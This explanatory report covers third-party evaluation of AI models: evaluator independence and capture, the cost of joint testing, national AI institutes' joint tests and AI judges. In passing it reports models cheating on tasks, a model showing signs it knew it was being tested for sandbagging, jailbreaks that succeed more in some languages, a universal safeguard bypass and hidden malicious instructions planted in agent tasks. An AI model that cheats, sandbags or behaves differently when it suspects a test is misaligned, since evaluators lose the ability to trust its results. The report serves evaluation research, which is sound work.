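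SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks and helped to write AEF-1, has described how it applies the standard. It asks developers for a version of the model close to the one they will release, and another without safety training or filters. It tells readers if it considers its access insufficient. It accepts money from some companies to cover its costs and discloses this, but takes no payment that depends on the results. It does not let any AI developer control its research.

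SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance". If SecureBio removes something, it states whether the removal affects the conclusions. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that readers see its findings in context.

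OpenAI's contracts have given the company more power than this. In November 2025 it published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One requires testers to submit research publications to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing", and another treats the tester's own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and pointed to critical work that testers had published. But a right to approve a report is much broader than a right to correct its facts. A tester who signed such a clause without other protections would not have the full control over the presentation of results that AEF-1 requires. The excerpts were illustrative, and individual evaluators may have negotiated better terms.

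When AI companies promised in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside their offices, the AI Evaluator Forum published stricter conditions for that work in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people initially signed it. The letter calls for evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, and that have no other significant business with them. It also asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for a company to rely on one friendly evaluator.

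### What companies want from outside evaluators

The developers' own guidance deals more with the uses and quality of outside tests than with evaluators' rights. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses. Outsiders can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can look for dangers with their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. They can also add expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

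For the hospital chatbot, the university could rerun the developer's 200-question test to catch scoring mistakes, but this would not reveal that the questions left out blood clots. The university would be more likely to notice that gap if it wrote its own questions with the hospital's clinicians. The Forum recommends confirmation alone for models far from dangerous thresholds, and suggests adding independent methods as models approach those thresholds.

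The Forum lets developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them, and says developers should provide "only the minimum information necessary". It also allows a developer's own employees to carry out the open-ended tests, if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original work. The developer then decides whether to share their findings outside the company. None of the Forum's four general principles (rigour, expertise, appropriate access and security) gives evaluators a right to publish.

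OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) focuses on the conclusions a test result can support. It recommends that evaluators state whether they are estimating a model's best performance, comparing models or testing safeguards, because each purpose requires a different setup. To estimate best performance, evaluators should use the strongest tools and prompts that a capable user would have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, even if some models could do better with other tools.

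OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success, as well as the success rate. If one attempt costs *k* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is

$$\frac{k}{p}$$

Even if a model completes an attack in only 5% of attempts, at $100 an attempt a success costs $2,000 on average, which many criminals could afford.

The playbook recommends that evaluators check whether the model cheated, refused to answer, had seen the questions before or deliberately did badly, and whether some questions were impossible to answer. These checks can change a result substantially. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers disqualified the successes in which the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

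Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by letting it learn that high scores might lead the developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was in a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence that the model won't deliberately underperform, because it may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

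The playbook gives good technical advice, in much more detail than the Frontier Model Forum's principles. OpenAI has an interest in some of it. For example, it asks evaluators who test its models' abilities to include at least one run with Codex, its own coding product. The request is sensible because many users will reach the model that way, and testers can use other software too. The playbook doesn't cover who pays the evaluator or who can stop publication, so an evaluator could follow all of its advice under a contract that let OpenAI block the report. It also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment.

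### Does working closely with companies lead to capture?

An evaluator becomes captured when it starts to serve the company it is supposed to examine. This can happen without a bribe if the evaluator comes to share the company's assumptions, hopes for a job there, or fears losing its access.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AEF's members are already too close to the industry. He traces much of their growth to money from effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and points to people who have moved between evaluators, funders and developers. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, one of the organisations he discusses, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

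Bak-Coleman's second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines the AEF-1 standard itself. By his reading, its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose any ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them, and it lets their donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the hypothetical example of a man who leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and sets up an evaluation organisation with their father's charitable money. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

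These ties may give evaluators reasons to be lenient, but they don't show that any evaluator changed a finding. Bak-Coleman's example is deliberately extreme, and outside testers have published unwelcome results. AISI, for instance, found a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, and OpenAI cites the finding. But readers can't tell from published results how many findings evaluators softened or never pursued.

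His hardest point to answer concerns future access. Suppose that a critical report would reduce an evaluator's chance of another contract from 80% to 50%, and that the contract is worth $1 million. Criticism then costs the evaluator

$$(0.8 - 0.5) \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$300{,}000$$

on average, even though the current payment doesn't depend on the findings. Disclosing the payment would not remove this pressure.

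A long contract that the company can't end over a bad report would reduce the pressure on evaluators to report favorably, at least until renewal. An article in Tech Policy Press suggested that AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum collecting the first contributions. Such a fund protects evaluators best if someone other than the companies chooses who gets the work. The Forum represents developers, so it would be a poor choice for selecting evaluators.

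Charnock and colleagues propose further protections for evaluators who work inside a company. Evaluators could rotate between reviews, have colleagues outside the company check their findings, and wait before taking a job with the developer or a rival. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues oppose banning everyone with past ties to a developer, because too few people have the right skills. Bak-Coleman's examples suggest that disclosure should at least cover past ties to developers, family relationships and job offers.

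Companies control access to unreleased models, so evaluators who stay away from companies may be unable to test those models. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people, so evaluators need to be willing to turn down bad terms.

### Does joint testing cost too much?

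Health researchers have long worked with patients, doctors and officials, and some doubt that it is always worthwhile. *The dark side of coproduction* (Oliver, Kothari and Mays, 2019) describes harm to the research itself, the research process and the wider cause of scholarship, as well as professional and personal risks for the people involved. Partners with different interests may pull a study in different directions, and researchers can lose time, goodwill or their reputation for independence. The paper finds little agreement on what co-production is meant to achieve and no strong evidence of its effects, so it advises caution.

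Their argument is about health research, and they did not measure whether the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. It still applies to the hospital test, where four organisations must meet and negotiate, and clinicians spend 100 hours marking answers. Embedded reviews also take up the time of companies' engineers, lawyers and security staff, according to Charnock and colleagues, who nevertheless expect the benefits to be much greater. They suggest standard contracts and a single contact person at the company to limit this burden. They consider the burden relatively heavier for evaluators, since few organisations can do the work and their staff may have to drop other tests.

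Whether a joint test is worth its cost depends partly on how often the partners will use it. Suppose that the hospital and its partners need 400 hours to set up their test and 60 hours for each run, while an outside firm would need 160 hours for every separate test. After *n* tests, the joint approach is cheaper if

$$400 + 60n < 160n$$

which means from the fifth test onwards. For a chatbot that the developer updates every month, the partners would recover their investment within half a year. For a single decision about a product that will not change, they should hire the firm, unless it can't get the patient questions or medical judgement that it needs.

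Oliver and colleagues recommend that partners first decide which outcomes they want, and for whom, and then choose a form of collaboration that could produce them. For many AI tests, that form will be less than full co-production. For example, a university can check a developer's calculations without forming a committee, and a deployer can contribute a few hundred realistic questions without helping to write the report.

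### Who is responsible when everyone took part?

If the hospital chatbot harms a patient after passing the test, the hospital might blame the university's questions, and the developer might point out that the regulator helped choose the threshold. The regulator may also hesitate to act against a product that passed a test the regulator helped design.

The partners can prevent some of this by recording who decided what. The university is responsible for the analysis, the developer for providing accurate technical information and fixing faults, and the hospital for the decision to launch. The regulator can help set the general standard and leave any ruling on this chatbot to employees who did not work on the test.

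Charnock and colleagues recommend something similar for reviews inside AI companies. One senior employee should be accountable for the response to the findings, and the company should publish which recommendations it will adopt and how. Serious problems that remain unresolved should go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government if other mechanisms fail. OpenAI's account of the gpt-oss review, which explains why it rejected some advice, meets part of this standard.

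However, partners may keep good records and still not act on a result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't influence the company's decisions. The hospital partners dealt with this by agreeing in advance which result would require nurse checks. An AI company could likewise commit to delaying a release if evaluators find a certain weakness, and readers could then see whether it kept its promise.

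### Public and private testing in other industries

Governments and companies have shared testing work in other fields for decades. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws lessons from eight case studies by outside academics and industry experts. The case studies cover civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals.

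Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it would have to comply with many of the rules that its recommendations to policymakers could influence. Outside experts wrote the case studies, but Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI drew the lessons for AI from them. Microsoft published the studies separately, so readers can check whether the lessons follow from them.

Drug testing shows how a company can pay for much of the work without controlling the outcome. Drug companies generally run and finance their own clinical trials, and since 1992 they have also paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews. But they can't choose a more lenient American reviewer, and they can't legally sell a new drug in the United States until the agency approves it. An AI developer that hires its own evaluator can choose the reviewer and, in most cases, release its model whatever the evaluator finds.

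Close cooperation between companies and governments carries risks, as the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 a House of Representatives committee concluded that the agency had delegated too much and weakened its own oversight. The agency involved Boeing's engineers because they knew the aircraft better than it did, but it needed enough expertise of its own to question what they told it.

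Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors keep their own people on site. Charnock and colleagues report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must give the inspectors secure offices and read-only access to relevant systems. Inspectors have legal authority to be on site, so they don't need the company to invite them back, although they may still become too friendly with its staff.

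Under Illinois's SB 315, large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has committed to making the arrangement permanent. With that access, evaluators could see more of a company's work than most laws now require, but the companies would still choose which evaluators get access.

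## Joint tests by national AI institutes

An evaluator's finding about a model is easier to trust if a second body can repeat the test and get the same result. National AI institutes could be that second body, since AI companies don't own them. But their checks help only if competent institutes normally agree when they test the same model. The Network has published three joint testing exercises that examine why they sometimes disagree.

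| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking, all unnamed |
| Tasks | Mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud and data leaks by agents, hacking |
| Languages | English, and 14 for general knowledge | 10 for harmful requests | 9 for fraud and leaks |
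| Size | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 harmful requests per language | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language, 119 hacking tasks |
| Scoring | Software compared answers with a key | An AI judge and people | Two AI judges and people; success rates for hacking |

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the aim of the institutes' July exercise as improving testing methods, "not ranking models" (*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025).

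### A mathematics test with three different scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes wanted to study the process of joint testing, so they chose benchmarks that were already too easy for leading models.

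One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, more than five points below the highest score.

The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. One was the limit on answer length, which can cut the model off before it reaches a conclusion if set too low. The other was output parsing, the step in which software picks the final answer out of the model's text. For example, a program that expects "1200" may reject "$1,200" or pick up a number from the model's working instead.

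After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. The standard GSM8K test has 1,319 questions, so if Singapore used all of them, the corrections added about 83 right answers.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes used different prompts on purpose. They scored answers with F1, which gives partial credit. If *P* is the share of the model's words that match the official answer, and *R* is the share of the official answer that the model reproduced, then

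$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The model scored 73.3 when the UK gave it basic instructions and no examples, 77.5 when Singapore added four examples, and 82.7 when the US asked it to reason before answering and spent extra time improving the prompt. All three scores are valid. The UK's score is closer to what a casual user would see, and the US score is closer to what a determined user could achieve.

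The US also tested the model's general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. The institutes suggested that native speakers could help make such tests fairer. They also discussed registering the details of a test, which would expose many differences in method before anyone ran it.

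### Harmful requests in ten languages

The next exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore and Japan led this part. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran them all on its Moonshot testing software, and native speakers at the institutes judged the answers.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The complete test set had 251 jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules), 148 prompts about private information, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some languages, such as Cantonese and Farsi, were tested with only part of the set. An answer was acceptable if it neither helped with nor encouraged the harm.

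One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but all languages were within about 10 to 15 points of it. On privacy, however, English scores were about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other.

Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japan's analysis, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. South Korea found 127 cases in which a jailbreak worked on the model in only one of the two languages, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. If the model were equally safe in both languages and the cases were independent, the chance of a split this uneven would be less than one in a million.

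Translation could change what a prompt was testing. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy". Another prompt used *The Waste Land* to test whether a model would help with copyright infringement. The Canadian annotators pointed out that T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt did not test for infringement under Canadian law.

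Vij and colleagues recommended adapting prompts to each culture. This makes a test more realistic, but the institutes then no longer ask the same questions. A literal translation keeps the questions the same but may produce some that no local user would ask. An institute should adapt its prompts if it wants to know whether a model is safe in Malaysia, but change them as little as possible if it wants to compare its procedures with Canada's.

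Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests themselves, with the same settings but slightly different computing arrangements. This was the closest the exercise came to an independent repeat. Vij and colleagues did not compare these results with Singapore's, so readers can't tell how well they matched. Singapore had repeated its own tests three times in English and twice in Japanese and judged the results consistent enough to rely on one run per language.

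The UK led a separate set of hacking tests on Mistral Large. The institutes ran 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark in English and Korean, ten times in each language, for a total of 800 runs. They also gave the model 13,000 prompts contributed by France, ten times each. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no success rates for these tests. It says the institutes improved on the pilot by agreeing their prompts at the start and using the same software, Inspect, which saved them time reconciling their logs afterwards. The summary warns readers not to use any of the results to decide whether a model is unsafe or fit for release.

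### Testing agents

In July 2025, nine members of the Network moved on to testing agents. The United States was not among them, although the hacking tests used its version of Cybench. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

Singapore led the tests of fraud and data leaks. The two agents used simulated tools, so they could not actually send money or steal a password. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity document. In others the user's request was harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were vague or less obviously risky, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

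The larger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average, with pass rates from about 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one averaged 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

These pass rates were much lower than in the February exercise. Seah and colleagues thought this might mean that models are less safe as agents, but acknowledged that the two exercises used different models and tasks. The scoring also mixes safety with competence, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless request and, on some harmless tasks, if it couldn't work the tools. About 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in such execution failures.

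Incompetence can also make an agent look safer. When a harmless task contained a hidden malicious instruction, both agents did better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian annotators suspected that the agents were worse at following the malicious instruction in Farsi. If so, the agents may become more dangerous in Farsi as their command of the language improves. France therefore recommended examining pass rates separately for each kind of task, because an overall rate is extremely hard to interpret.

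The Canadian contributors calculated the larger agent's overall pass rate in English as 57.1%, while the French contributors calculated it as 60%. The two groups may have differed in how they counted tasks that were impossible to judge. Leaving eight such tasks out of the total of 156 would be enough to explain the gap.

The institutes also learned that agents detect unrealistic tools. One agent filled in a social security application with a fake identity and then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly", so the testers couldn't tell whether it would have helped a real criminal.

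The UK led the hacking tests. The EU's AI Office and Australia were two of the three members that ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). They tested two open models, called Model E and Model F, on Cybench's 40 tasks and 79 tasks from the InterCode benchmark. The institutes began with the same settings and then changed one setting at a time.

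The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect on scores. In the comparison of prompts, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on InterCode but only 10.5% on Cybench. Two alternative prompts lowered its InterCode score to about 62%, though prompts had no significant effect overall in a statistical model of all the results.

When the testers removed the Python tool, both agents usually found a way to run Python through the command line. On InterCode, this workaround increased token use 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Two institutes that give agents different tools might therefore get similar scores if the token limit is high but very different scores if it is low.

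Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens gave almost no extra successes. Model E used all its tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but mostly by repeating itself. Seah and colleagues warned that this finding might not hold for better models. It did not hold for Mythos Preview, which was still improving at 100 million tokens when AISI tested it in 2026.

Some attempts failed because of the testers' mistakes. One InterCode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of similar mistakes in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Many of the affected tasks could still be solved, but the mistakes probably lowered the scores.

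The report contains an error about temperature, the setting that controls randomness. In the detailed results, Model E got worse as the temperature rose, and its average InterCode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings. The key findings section gives this result for Model F instead. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, repeats the key findings' version. Because the models are anonymous, outsiders can't run them to check which version is correct.

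AISI's account of the Network's meeting in July 2026 mentions no fourth exercise. By then the members had turned to writing guidance, and they planned further guidance on agents.

### How often automated judges agreed with people

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the institutes tested whether an AI model could score the answers. In February 2025, Vij and colleagues compared one AI judge with native speakers:

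| Language | Judge and human disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The most common problem was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. The AI judge often scored the answer on the warning and missed the advice. In one French test, the model was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The judge marked the secret as safe even though the model had replied that it couldn't reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012".

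These percentages depend on what counts as a disagreement. The French annotators reported that the judge agreed with them in 97% of cases on whether an answer was acceptable, but less often on whether it was a refusal.

A low rate of disagreement can also hide a poor judge. Japan published its results for 400 answers from each model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
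| Of these, caught by the AI judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers wrongly rejected by the judge | 0 | 0 |

The AI judge missed half of Model 1's bad answers and nearly two-thirds of Model 2's. It still agreed with the humans on whether Model 2's answers were acceptable in 95% of cases, but most of those answers were harmless, so approving every one would have produced 92.5% agreement. The judge can still save work, because people could trust its rejections and read only the answers it approved.

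AI judges disagreed with people more often when assessing agents. In July 2025, one judge differed from people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Judges can make more mistakes with an agent because they must assess every step it took as well as its final answer. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people counted this as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

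The two exercises used different judges, so the change may not be entirely due to agents. The human annotators' instructions also changed. In February, the Japanese annotators could see the AI judge's verdict before they gave their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. In July, Singapore kept the verdicts off the main annotation sheet.

The ranking of languages also changed. Kiswahili was among the best in February and among the worst in July. Telugu was near the bottom both times, so the evidence that AI judges perform poorly in it is stronger. AI judges were usually more lenient than people, but in July both judges were stricter than people in Mandarin. An institute therefore can't correct an AI judge's scores by subtracting a fixed number of points, and needs to check a sample by hand in each language.

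Native speakers are a better standard than the AI judge, but they disagree with each other. South Korea used four reviewers, who often differed and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. Only one person did the Telugu annotation in February, so some of what looks like an error by the judge may be that person's unusual opinion. The institutes could measure this by having at least two people score the same answers independently.

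### How measurement laboratories check one another

Laboratories that measure physical things find such problems with a routine called interlaboratory comparison. An organiser might send several laboratories identical bottles of water containing a known amount of lead. Each laboratory measures the lead with its usual method and reports a result with an uncertainty. The organiser compares each result with the known amount.

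A common measure of agreement is

$$E = \frac{x_{\text{lab}} - x_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{U_{\text{lab}}^2 + U_{\text{ref}}^2}}$$

where *x*<sub>lab</sub> is the laboratory's result and *x*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference value. Each *U* is an expanded uncertainty, usually twice the standard error, which gives a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The result is acceptable if *E* is between −1 and 1.

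The denominator is the expanded uncertainty of the difference between the two values, if their errors are independent. An *E* above 1 or below −1 therefore means that the two values differ by more than their uncertainties can readily explain.

Suppose that an institute reports that a model solves 62 ± 6% of a set of hacking tasks, while the reference is 70 ± 5%. Then

$$E = \frac{62 - 70}{\sqrt{6^2 + 5^2}} = \frac{-8}{7.81} \approx -1.02$$

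which is just outside the limit. If the institute had reported 64 ± 6%, *E* would be −0.77, comfortably inside.

Failing once doesn't prove that a laboratory is bad. About one sound result in 20 will fall outside the limits by chance. If ten sound institutes took part, the chance that at least one would fail is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Passing doesn't prove that an institute tests well, either. An institute that reported 62 ± 7% would pass with a score of −0.93, but only because it stated a larger uncertainty. Organisers should also check whether each institute's uncertainty is small enough to be useful.

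The 2024 pilot provides enough information to try the method on real results. The UK reported 94.8 ± 0.6 on the mathematics test and the US 96.4 ± 0.5, but the Network did not state what the ± figures meant. For a test with 1,319 questions they match one standard error, so the expanded uncertainties would be about 1.2 and 1.0. The same calculation gives Singapore, which reported no uncertainty, about 1.66 before the correction and 1.05 after it. With the American score standing in as the reference, the results are:

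| Result | Gap from the American score | *E* |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, before correction | −6.5 | −3.35 |
| Singapore, after correction | −0.2 | −0.14 |
| UK | −1.6 | −1.02 |

The method would have flagged Singapore's original score immediately and accepted the corrected one. It also puts the British score at the limit, although the Network described the final results as aligned. If the ± figures were already expanded uncertainties, the British *E* would be about −2, a clear failure. Institutes should therefore state which kind of uncertainty they are reporting.

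By the same reasoning, the British and American scores on the reading test give an *E* of −9.4. The two institutes had deliberately used different prompts, so this doesn't make either of them incompetent. Measurement laboratories often use different methods too, but they are all trying to measure the same quantity.

### Why AI models are harder to compare than bottles of water

The first difficulty with AI tests is that they have no true reference value. An organiser can add a known amount of lead to water, but nobody can prepare a model with a known level of hacking ability. A model's success rate depends on the prompts, tools and budget, so it has a definite value only once the testers agree on these.

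The average of all the institutes' results could serve as a reference, but a mistake by one would shift it. In the pilot, the average before the correction was

$$\frac{89.9 + 94.8 + 96.4}{3} = 93.7$$

which made the American score look 2.7 points too high. The median, 94.8, was less affected. With only three institutes, though, two that made the same mistake would outvote the one that was right.

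Institutes could avoid this problem by checking one step at a time. For example, an organiser could give every institute the same 400 recorded answers to score, using scores from a panel of native speakers as the agreed reference. Comparing each institute's scores with the panel's would reveal faulty parsing and lenient judges, but not weak prompts, since no institute would be running the model.

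Shared questions cause a different problem. Suppose that a faulty question or misnamed file shifts every institute's score by the same amount *b*. Two institutes' results are then

$$x_1 = p + b + e_1, \qquad x_2 = p + b + e_2$$

where *p* is the model's real success rate and *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> are the institutes' own errors. When they subtract one result from the other, both *p* and *b* disappear. Every institute that used the InterCode task with the wrong file name could have got the same low score, and their agreement would have hidden the fault.

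Shared questions can also make the uncertainty of the difference look too large. Much of the British and American uncertainty in mathematics came from the choice of questions. But if both institutes used the same questions, that choice can't explain why their scores differed. If *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> are the standard errors and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, the standard error of the difference is

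$$\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 - 2\rho u_1 u_2}$$

An assumed correlation of 0.5 moves the British *E* from −1.02 to −1.44, which makes the gap between the institutes harder to attribute to chance. The institutes could calculate the actual correlation by comparing which questions the model got right in each test, but the Network published only total scores.

A sealed bottle of water can stay much the same for months, but developers update or withdraw closed models, so a second institute may not be able to test the version that the first one did. The joint exercises mostly used open-weight models, which anyone can keep unchanged. But the models that institutes test before release are often closed, and a joint exercise on Llama can't show that two institutes would agree about an unreleased model they each have for a week.

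Interlaboratory comparison can still be useful for AI. It works best when the institutes fix the model, questions, tools and budget, and test only whether they can all carry out the same procedure. They can then change one thing at a time to learn how much each change affects the results. The pilot did something close to this in mathematics and found real mistakes.

### Could one country accept another's results?

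If Japan could rely on a British hacking test, it could spend its own budget on tests in Japanese, and the developer would deal with one fewer institute. Participants at the Network's first meeting wanted something similar. They called for global testing methods and hoped to avoid a "patchwork" of national regimes (Swift, 2024, *Need for global AI safety-testing harmony voiced at initial meeting*).

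Chemical safety has had such an arrangement since 1981. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, a company that wants to sell a pesticide in several countries can usually test its toxicity once. The test must follow the procedure in an OECD Test Guideline, and the laboratory must comply with the OECD's Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which cover areas including written study plans, equipment, quality assurance and record storage. National authorities inspect the laboratories, and experts from other countries check the inspectors' work. The other participating countries must accept data that meet these conditions.

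They only have to accept the data, so one government may approve the pesticide and another ban it based on the same study. In 2019 the OECD estimated that its chemical safety programme, which is built around this system, saved governments and industry about €309 million a year. The OECD runs the programme, so it had an interest in a high figure, but avoiding repeated tests clearly saves money, and it also spares laboratory animals.

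AI institutes are far from meeting comparable conditions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which followed the exercises, gives them some common advice, but advice leaves testers more freedom than a fixed procedure would. None of the three exercises included an inspection of an institute's laboratory practice or required one member to accept another's data.

The exercises give good evidence that institutes can improve their methods by working together. The pilot uncovered a faulty score, agreeing prompts in advance saved time in the February exercise, and in July the institutes applied lessons from February, such as using two AI judges. The exercises give much weaker evidence that the institutes' results are equivalent. Only the pilot published separate scores from several institutes, for one old model on two easy tests. In the later exercises, Singapore ran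 the main tests for everyone, and the report on the July hacking tests gives results by model and benchmark rather than by institute.

The exercises also do not show that joint testing leads to better decisions. The institutes mostly chose models that were already public, kept many results anonymous and told readers not to judge a model's fitness for release from the February results. These choices were reasonable for studying methods, but to show an effect on decisions, the Network would need a case in which a government or developer acted differently because several institutes had tested a model together.

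Accepting foreign results too readily can also leave errors undetected. If the US and UK had accepted Singapore's first mathematics score, nobody would have found the error. Repeating a test is wasteful only if the first result was right, and the institutes don't yet know how often first results are right.

Countries would save little by accepting each other's scores on a school mathematics benchmark, because it is cheap to repeat. They would save most on tests such as AISI's cyber ranges, which need expert builders and very large token budgets. The exercises haven't compared institutes on tests of that kind, so the results most useful to accept have the least evidence behind them.

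For those tests, a country could start by accepting another institute's transcripts but not its score. Japanese experts could read the transcripts of a British test, score them themselves and look for cheating or broken tools. They would avoid most of the cost of running the model and could catch a parsing error like Singapore's. But they couldn't tell what the model would have done with better prompts or a larger budget, so they would still need to run some of their own tests.

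## Shared guidance, software and records of results

Experts at the Japanese institute can rescore a transcript from the British institute only if they can open the file and see which model, prompt and tools produced it. To reuse each other's work, the two institutes need some common practices. They can establish these by following the same written guidance, running the same software or storing their results in the same format.

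### From San Diego to the first guidance document

CAISI hosted the Network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and companies and technical organisations took part. On 30 January 2026 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published its own draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments by 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

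Two weeks later the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions. The points AISI lists are mostly general. For example, evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, estimate the uncertainty, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The open questions included how flexible report templates should be, what to prioritise, what to share, how to test whole AI systems as well as models, and whether evaluators should use risk models, which are theories of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm.

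Canada has since published a paper on sharing, France one on priorities, and Singapore one on whole systems. AISI's account of the July meeting in Seoul mentions no paper on risk models or templates.

The American draft came before the Network's guidance. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) noted that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and said CAISI would keep using the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". The guidance that the Network completed in July builds on NIST AI 800-2 and cites the initial draft. Ten members therefore got a document within about seven months of the San Diego meeting, but it is based partly on a text that NIST had released for revision.

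### The procedure, step by step

The Network's *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests and have software or an AI judge score the results. For example, a tax authority might hire such an evaluator to choose between two models that could help its staff answer taxpayers' letters.

The evaluator first writes down this objective, then defines what the test will measure, which the guidance calls the measurement construct. "Knowledge of tax" is too vague, so the evaluator could write "ability to answer questions about personal income tax, excluding company tax, under current law". These questions require both legal knowledge and arithmetic, so the evaluator should score the two separately to tell whether a model misread the law or miscalculated.

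Next, the evaluator surveys existing benchmarks and reads some of their questions. A benchmark on which both models score 98% won't help the evaluator choose between them, and one written for an old tax year may have answers that are now wrong. The evaluator should also consider whether the models have trained on the questions.

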